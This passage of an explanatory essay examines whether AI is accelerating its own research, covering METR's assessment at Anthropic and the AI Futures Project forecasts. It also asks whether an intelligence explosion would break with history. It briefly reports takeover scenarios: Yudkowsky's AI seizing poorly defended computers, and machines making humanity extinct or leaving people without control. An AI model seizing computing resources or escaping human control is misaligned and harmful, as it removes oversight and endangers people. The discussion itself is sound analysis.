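Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*. At a low elasticity, labour and computing power are *complements*, like drivers and lorries, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. At a high elasticity they are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A common formula is

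speed of research = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *L* is labour, *C* is computing power and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* times *C*. With computing power fixed at 1, it gives these speeds:

| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
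| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no increase in research labour can more than double the speed of research. At an elasticity of 2, a thousandfold increase makes research 266 times faster. But the two elasticities give almost the same speed-up when labour doubles, so a laboratory that had only doubled its research labour could hardly tell which one applied.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labour and computing power were good substitutes in their baseline version of the formula, but complements in a version that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. The data cover only four companies over eleven years, and the answer depends on whether experiments on small models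 can stand in for experiments on large ones.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is strongest here. The AI Futures Project accepts that faster coding matters less as a laboratory runs short of computing power. But a laboratory that can do much more thinking could choose research that needs fewer experiments, and researchers with better taste would waste fewer of them. These replies make an early stall seem less likely, though they don't show that thinking can replace experiments indefinitely. In August 2026, the group changed its model to include the training needed before a software improvement takes effect, which lowered the model's probability of a very fast takeoff.

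### From faster coding to faster progress

How fast programmers write code, how fast a laboratory's research advances and how fast its models' capabilities grow are different quantities, though people often treat them as one. A large increase in coding speed can lead to a much smaller increase in the rate at which capabilities grow.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Suppose that coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, the team as a whole works about 1.8 times as fast. With the same computing power, its software progress is then about 1.4 times as fast. If half the growth in capability comes from this progress and half from larger training runs, whose growth hasn't sped up,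 capability grows only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The largest reported gains are in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

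Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold rise in code output still implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the output of code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work does not limit output so strictly. However, engineers may be writing code that was not worth writing before, and others at METR disagree with Kwa.

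Controlled evidence suggests a much smaller speed-up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study in which AI sped up developers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

Surveys give higher numbers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In a wider survey that May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the work's value ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise less than speed because the tasks that AI makes very quick are often ones nobody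 would otherwise have bothered to do.

METR (2026) also criticized how Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February risk report. It noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended larger samples and more finely graded answers.

In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

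A more open-ended test concerned whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and how much of it could be closed. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, designing every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

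Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures are weak evidence of how models compare with people, because the sample included only human mistakes and another copy of Claude did the judging. They are better evidence that the models' judgement is improving.

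OpenAI has published a similar account of its own work. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about the subject, highlights a chart of how coding agents have changed the daily routine of OpenAI's researchers. Like most of Anthropic's figures, the chart shows how people work, not how fast the models improve.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on growth in capability comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

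METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

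This is a change of growth regime if it lasts, but its size is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

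The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the speed. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Tadepalli points to a different use of computers, the experiments that researchers run before the main training. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and computing power would make research twice as fast, while doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This matters for the feedback loop because AI can keep supplying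 labour through better software, but supplying more computers also takes factories and money.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that evidence could help other AI developers. The company's public account had also been more reassuring than its private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly acknowledged in August a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. In a private version of that report, the company's central estimate was only slightly under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

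A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, it is much less clear that the second condition is met.

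### The forecasts of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts repeatedly over the year. Its milestones are:

- An *Automated Coder* is AI so useful for programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.
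- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April; Superhuman AI Researcher at even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
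| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 (all authors); Top-Expert-Dominating AI: 35–65% before 2028 |

The dates for coding in the first two rows are medians. The dates in the December forecast were three to five years later than those in the group's previous model, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier, mainly because the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months.

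In August, the group added a simple calculation based on coding speed. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. If AI really made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives spring 2030. A 25-fold disagreement about AI's present benefit shifts the date by only two years, so the doubling time matters a great deal.

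The doubling time rests on weak evidence. The figure from surveys of Anthropic staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier survey reported a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one reported a different kind of average. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is longer than these surveys imply, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower.

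Within three months, METR reported a larger effect than the August forecast had predicted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the report to imply that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Four fifths of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate is about 0.7.) Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. By this measure, Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group had judged that AI progress overall was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

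The forecasters stress that making capabilities grow 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. On the assumptions used earlier for coding, research would have to go 2.4 times as fast, which would require researchers to be about five times as productive. That is a little above what Anthropic's staff reported in March and far above what the METR study of developers found. If computing power for experiments grew in step with labour, researchers would need to be only 2.4 times as productive.

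The new dates come from several methods. Extending the recent pace of improvement in research taste, without any further acceleration, gives the second half of 2027. Extending reported gains in labour gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required AI's effect to have been only 1.2 in May.

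These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since most use data from the same company. The argument also relies heavily on a result that was very unlikely under the model. The forecasters treat this as a reason to doubt the model, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. If the true acceleration was 1.4, as it appears when other developers' models are included, and AI caused half of it, then AI's effect was 1.2, and most of the case for moving the dates disappears.

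### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps to build AI, but not that this leads to an intelligence explosion. Lambert's March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that recursive self-improvement needs a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

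One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a single test, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. The experiment on weak supervisors fits this well, since the agents got excellent scores but their method did not transfer cleanly.

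*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The agent produces a burst of progress when it arrives. How long the burst lasts depends on whether the agent's abilities grow faster than it uses up the improvements within its reach.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher can find useful work for three or four, and some can manage thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 good tasks a day. Many copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Lambert thought it nearly impossible to direct 10,000 agents at one problem, but OpenAI did so six months later with the Navier–Stokes equations. Nobody knows how many of those agents it needed.

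The last source of friction is that people decide who gets the computers. Lambert doubts that any company would hand AI systems billions of dollars' worth of them to run research from start to finish. This is a prediction about companies' choices, which competition could change.

Anthropic answers the worry about narrowness by pointing out that great new ideas arrive years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at this kind of work. If people only choose directions, each of them can steer far more work than before, even if AI never develops good taste.

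Lambert predicted that progress would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, but whether it does depends on the scale used to measure it. The AI Futures Project assumes that the Epoch index rises by a fixed number of points each time *effective compute*, which combines computing power with software efficiency, grows tenfold. Under that assumption, a straight line on the index means exponential growth in effective compute. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, a line twice as steep would mean it was growing a hundredfold a year.

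METR's result counts against a constant slope, but Lambert had expected a big step in 2026 as companies reorganized their work around agents. He wrote that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but easy improvements can run out without warning.

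A single doubling of speed is consistent with both accounts. In Lambert's account, AI speeds up research once and the pace then settles at the new level. In the AI Futures Project's account, AI's contribution keeps growing, from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November and beyond. Another measurement at Anthropic in late 2027 could distinguish between them. A figure still near 1.7 would favour Lambert's account, while a figure of 3 or 4 would be hard to explain without strong feedback, unless computing power for experiments had grown to match.

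## Whether it would be a break with all earlier human history

A strong feedback loop inside a few laboratories would be a break in the history of AI. A break with all earlier human history would have to reach much further. People who expect one usually have three claims in mind:

- The world economy, or human knowledge, would grow faster than ever before.
- The cause of that growth would be new, because the human brain has so far been behind all recorded progress.
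- People living before the change could not predict what life would be like after it.

The claim about growth concerns a change of growth regime, and the claim about its cause concerns a change of mechanism. The claim about prediction differs in kind because it concerns what people can know in advance. Only the claim about growth can be tested against a long numerical record.

### The population curve of 1960

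The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites as a warning was the work of the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Animals that compete for food usually multiply more slowly as they become more crowded. Von Foerster's group supposed that people, who can talk and cooperate, might do the opposite, so that a larger population would grow at a higher rate. They fitted this idea to about two thousand years of population estimates and arrived at roughly

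N = 179 / T^0.99

where *N* is the world's population in billions and *T* is the number of years left until late 2026. The exponent is almost 1, so the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. This is singular growth.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

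The last actual figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The exact date, Friday 13 November, was a joke. Gibbs (2026) explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026) adds in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster did not believe the forecast and expected social or biological control to stop the growth first.

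The formula still predicted total population well for three decades. Alan MacEachern, a historian whom Gibbs interviewed, says it began to fail around 1993. But the growth rate had fallen below what the formula required years earlier, a change that someone looking only at the totals would have missed. In the figures from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), population grew by about 2.0% a year in the 1960s and 1.8% in the 1980s, when the formula required about 2.4%.

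Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because food or land ran short. The model left out that possibility. An acceleration that has lasted for centuries can therefore end long before it reaches a physical limit.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer's paper explains both why the curve held for so long and why it bent. The explanation for the acceleration goes like this:

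1. Making an invention costs the same however many people go on to use it.
2. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast.
3. For most of history, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones, because populations grew until incomes fell back to their old level.
4. So the larger the population, the faster technology improves, and the faster the population itself can grow.

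In symbols, if *p* is the population and *c* is a constant, then

(dp/dt)/p = cp

Kremer found that the population growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for every additional billion people. This corresponds to the equation for the feedback loop, dA/dt = kA^r, with an exponent of 2. By that rule, today's population of 8.3 billion should be growing by more than 4% a year, but the real rate is about 1%.

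Kremer tested the theory on places that had lost contact with one another, because ideas cross borders and a small country such as Belgium can use inventions from everywhere. Rising seas had separated these places at the end of the last ice age by flooding the land bridges between them. By 1500, the Old World, which had the most land and so presumably the most people at the start, had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre. The Americas, which had cities and calendars, had about 0.36. Mainland Australia, where everyone lived by hunting and gathering, had 0.026. Tasmania lacked even Australia's boomerangs and spear-throwers. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect, the chance of the five places falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

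The test is ingenious, but it has only five data points, and a large continent has other advantages, such as more plants and animals to domesticate. Also, when Kremer set the simple version of the model to match the Old World, it gave the Americas about a sixth of their actual population density.

*A note on historical economic growth* describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more people and then more ideas. The loop weakened once incomes rose far enough for people to want smaller families. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, and stopped producing more inventors. AI could restore the loop, because output would buy computers that do research, without the twenty years it takes to raise a person.

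### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson thinks the rate of economic growth changed a few times in history and otherwise held steady. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which was later revised, he fitted world output over the past two million years with three periods of exponential growth. His formula allows each transition between periods to be sharp or gradual.

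| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Growth it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | Over 580-fold so far |

The model's date for industry is two and a half centuries after the first steam-powered mills. That looks absurd, but it follows from how gradual the transition is in the model. Farming competed with foraging for the same land and replaced it fairly abruptly, while industry and farming helped each other grow, so the economy is still only halfway from farming's growth rate to industry's.

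Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also compares foraging with the growth of the largest animal brains, which took 34 million years to double in size, and finds that foraging output doubled about 150 times as fast. If the next era brings a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At the slowest of these rates, it would grow more within six years of the first noticeable effect than in the previous two million years.

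This forecast rests on only two or three ratios and depends heavily on how Hanson joins the eras. In another version that fits almost as well, he adds four exponential terms, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that is hard to interpret. The same reasoning gives a next doubling time of between about 19 days and four years.

The timing is even less certain. If each era adds about as much growth as the earlier ones did, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. When Hanson fitted the model only to data up to 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth in output over the following century, but output grew 37-fold.

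Since then the model has erred in the other direction. Its fitted numbers imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Growth has so far not sped up toward the 6.3-year doubling time from which the model forecasts a jump to doubling in weeks. Hanson himself is cautious, writing in the abstract of a later version that the result "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time measured in days.

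### Whether the past was smooth or stepped

Kremer's and Hanson's accounts of past growth have different implications for AI. If growth has always accelerated smoothly, an explosion would be a return to the old trend, and the steady growth of the past two centuries would be the exception. If history consists of separate eras, an explosion would be one more transition. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, there is little historical reason to expect another.

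Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked the sources and found very little support for smooth acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for the period from 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Newer archaeological data did not clearly show the pattern either. A text on long-run world output from Equitable Growth similarly warns that agreement among the early population estimates doesn't make them correct.

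In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano uses some simple arithmetic to show how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the estimate for the year 1. Suppose the world grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and the year 1. Kremer's figures show only about a 40-fold rise in population over that earlier period, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the world merely doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives only 100-fold growth. That is close enough to 40 that errors in the estimates could account for the apparent acceleration.

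Christiano therefore accepted that the data from the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to be very informative, but he still preferred a model of smooth acceleration with random shocks. He argued that a model with three eras ought to fit better because it has more adjustable numbers, and that growth since 1500 does not look like a clean switch from one steady pace to another. Garfinkel answered that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ so much that he would expect them to grow differently. Farmers, for example, can accumulate draught animals and cleared fields, while people who move camp every few weeks can keep very little.

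Roodman has the most careful version of the smooth model. It includes random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries, and each shock affects all later growth. In his preferred fit, each doubling of the world economy takes about 68% as long as the one before, and output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign, not a literal forecast, that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could speed up greatly or collapse.

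Roodman also conceded that acceleration may come in episodes. His model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave a somewhat low probability to the economy being as large as it was by 1820. He added that episodic growth could still lead to an explosion. If one new era brings doubling times of weeks, the era after it could begin within days.

Studies of productivity in modern economies suggest that growth speeds up in steps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, confirm the pattern of constant amounts across countries and periods. If they are right, the percentage growth rate of a modern economy normally falls slowly and occasionally steps up.

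The evidence cannot settle which pattern is correct, but on any of them growth today is far faster than it was ten thousand years ago. An economy that doubled every year would grow far faster than any before it. But a factory town of 1900 also grew so fast that a forager's economy seems almost static by comparison. Faster growth alone is therefore a weak reason to call such an economy a break with all earlier history.

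### Whether the cause would be new

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 debate in which the two chose different historical precedents. Hanson described progress as a series of "storms" in which tools help to improve other tools. Most storms soon end, and he wrote that no more than three had been big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. If AI started another storm of that kind, it would belong in the same series as farming and industry.

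Yudkowsky replied that farming "sets too low a standard". He thought only the start of life and the arrival of human brains were comparable. Both changed the process that makes improvements, while farming and industry left the brain as it was.

Predictions about who would benefit depend on the choice of precedent. Hanson pointed out that the first form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed the smaller gaps mainly to people's ability to copy one another's methods, which shared standards made easier. He saw this as a good sign for the next transition, which he expected many firms and countries to share. Yudkowsky thought that a competitor whose output quickly becomes part of its own design could pull away before anyone copied it. An AI might also seize poorly defended computers and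 then keep others out, whereas two farmers can use the same idea at once.

Events in 2026 have so far supported Hanson's view on leaks. Contestants working offline, without the leading companies' models, have come close to those models' best scores on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it could help competitors, which suggests rivals are close enough to use it. But nobody has yet built the kind of system Yudkowsky had in mind, so these events are better evidence about the present race than about how it will end.

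Yudkowsky's most relevant precedent is the rise of humans, which is a single case. It shows that a new kind of mind can remake a planet, but we can't use it to estimate how often new kinds of mind do so, because we have no others to count and because nobody would be asking the question if humans had not risen.

The human precedent is also a poor guide to speed. By Hanson's estimates, our ancestors doubled their numbers only once every 224,000 years for most of the past two million. That was about 150 times faster than animal brains had grown, but still too slow for a visitor to notice in a thousand years. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that early humans had to build up knowledge from almost nothing, while an AI starts with everything people have written. This is a good reason to expect AI to have its effects sooner, but it comes from comparing the two cases, not from the precedent alone.

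Kremer's figures raise a different problem for the claim about the cause. Population growth rose from about 0.003% a year in 25,000 BC to 2% in the 1960s, some 650 times faster, while the human brain stayed much the same. More people, in better contact with one another, were enough to produce this increase. If AI only added hundreds of millions of workers about as good as people, it would extend the same trend, because growth would again speed up as more minds had more ideas.

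Something new would begin when each generation of minds was better than the last, and this drove progress more than growth in their number did. This is already partly true of AI development, but people still direct the work, so the shift is incomplete. It will likely remain a matter of degree for some time, with no date historians could agree on. Even so, this is the strongest of the three claims, because nothing in the history of farming or industry is like it.

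### The event horizon

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science fiction writers had been the first to feel the problem. They had once placed their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. Now, when they tried to extrapolate seriously, they met "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to home. The reasoning behind the image runs roughly as follows:

1. To predict exactly how someone will solve a hard problem, you have to be able to solve it yourself.
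2. People can't find all the solutions that a more intelligent mind would find.
3. After the change, more intelligent minds would decide most of what happens.
4. Therefore people can't predict what would happen.

The claim that people cannot predict what a smarter mind will do is true of the details but not necessarily of the outcome. A spectator who can't guess any of a strong chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat the club champion. Similarly, someone who knows an AI's goal and how capable it is can predict the outcome without predicting each action. The rules of chess fix the goal, but people might not know the goal of a transhuman AI, and then they could not predict the outcome either. How much people could predict about a future with such a system therefore depends partly on how well they understand its goals.

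Some things would stay predictable. No mind, however intelligent, could send a signal faster than light or run without energy. Vinge also wrote a good deal about what might follow the singularity. He thought that human extinction was possible, and that larger minds might use human-level ones as components. Some of these components might be so single-minded that we would now call them insane. He treated these ideas as guesses by analogy, but they still give some indication of what could happen.

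The future has always been hard to predict. Nobody in 1500 could have described an airport. Hanson remarks that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed as fantastic at the time as his own does now. Von Foerster's model failed to predict even the population 66 years ahead, because ordinary couples decided to have two children instead of five. The AI Futures Project had trouble forecasting even three months ahead, as METR's report showed in November 2026.

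The reason for the failure would be new. Throughout recorded history, people have understood one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. A historian can make sense of a Roman senator's letters because the senator feared disgrace, loved his children and lost his temper, as people do today. This method might fail completely with a mind built differently from ours. That is the strongest form of Vinge's claim, but it depends on such minds being the cause of progress. If progress came from very fast minds that otherwise resembled ours, much of the old method would still work.

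If there are still people after such a change, they might also understand much of it, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding it, so mathematicians can learn from a construction that none of them would have thought of.

### How large a break would have to be

Thorstad uses the phrase "discontinuity in human history" for a strong claim, that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and our fate depends on them. If all went well, people might live on as digital copies of themselves, but machines could also make humanity extinct or irrelevant.

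Thorstad then works out how much growth this takes. At 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still need twenty. Many defenders therefore assume faster growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has risen a thousandfold after 17.9 and becomes infinite after 18. Most of the increase comes in the last few weeks, so the model depends on growth accelerating throughout.

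This standard is fair for the most ambitious predictions but too strict as a general test of whether there has been a break with earlier history. The Aztecs lost control of their world to people who were no more intelligent than they were but had ships, steel and diseases. A society that handed its research, armies and administration to machines of roughly human ability could lose control in a similar way. Showing that this was a break would not require showing that the machines were a thousand times more intelligent than people, and nobody knows what such a multiple would mean. Thorstad himself asks for a clearer notion of intelligence when others use such large multiples, and he says that weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration.

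### How fast AI spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would change society quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organizations can change. Factory owners gained little when they just replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they rebuilt whole factories around the motors, which took decades. Hospitals and courts have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, since their mistakes can ruin lives.

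Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend this to every imaginable AI. In a late 2025 article written jointly with the *AI 2027* forecasters, both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much more general systems arrive, and that such systems would not be normal if someone built and deployed them soon. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how close those systems are and how fast anyone could put them to use.

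The events of 2026 fit both parts of this. Adoption in software has been fast, as Anthropic's own use of Claude and the rewriting of Bun showed. But adoption is easiest at an AI laboratory, which makes the product, employs experts in using it and can test most of the results by running them. The feedback loop also runs there, so slow adoption in hospitals would do little to hold it back. Slow adoption would, however, delay the effects on everyone else, and the change must reach them to be a break in human history.

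Growth statistics would show such a break only late. Suppose an automated sector makes up a thousandth of the world economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. The whole economy grows by 3.1% in the first year and 5.6% in the sixth, which could be mistaken for an unusually good year. In the eleventh, it grows by 45%. Christiano has described a similar process but doubts it would be this abrupt, because the automated sector would still need inputs from the rest of the economy.

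Hanson suggests looking for the next era in the same way, by finding something small that already grows at the new pace. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. The obvious candidate today is the fast-growing computing capacity for running AI agents. But Hanson warns that fast-growing activities almost always slow down when they become large enough for the rest of the economy to limit them. Computer hardware had already doubled every year or two for decades without making the world economy grow at that pace. Any difference this time would have to come from what the computers can do. If they replace the people who are now in short supply, the rest of the economy would limit the growth of computing less.
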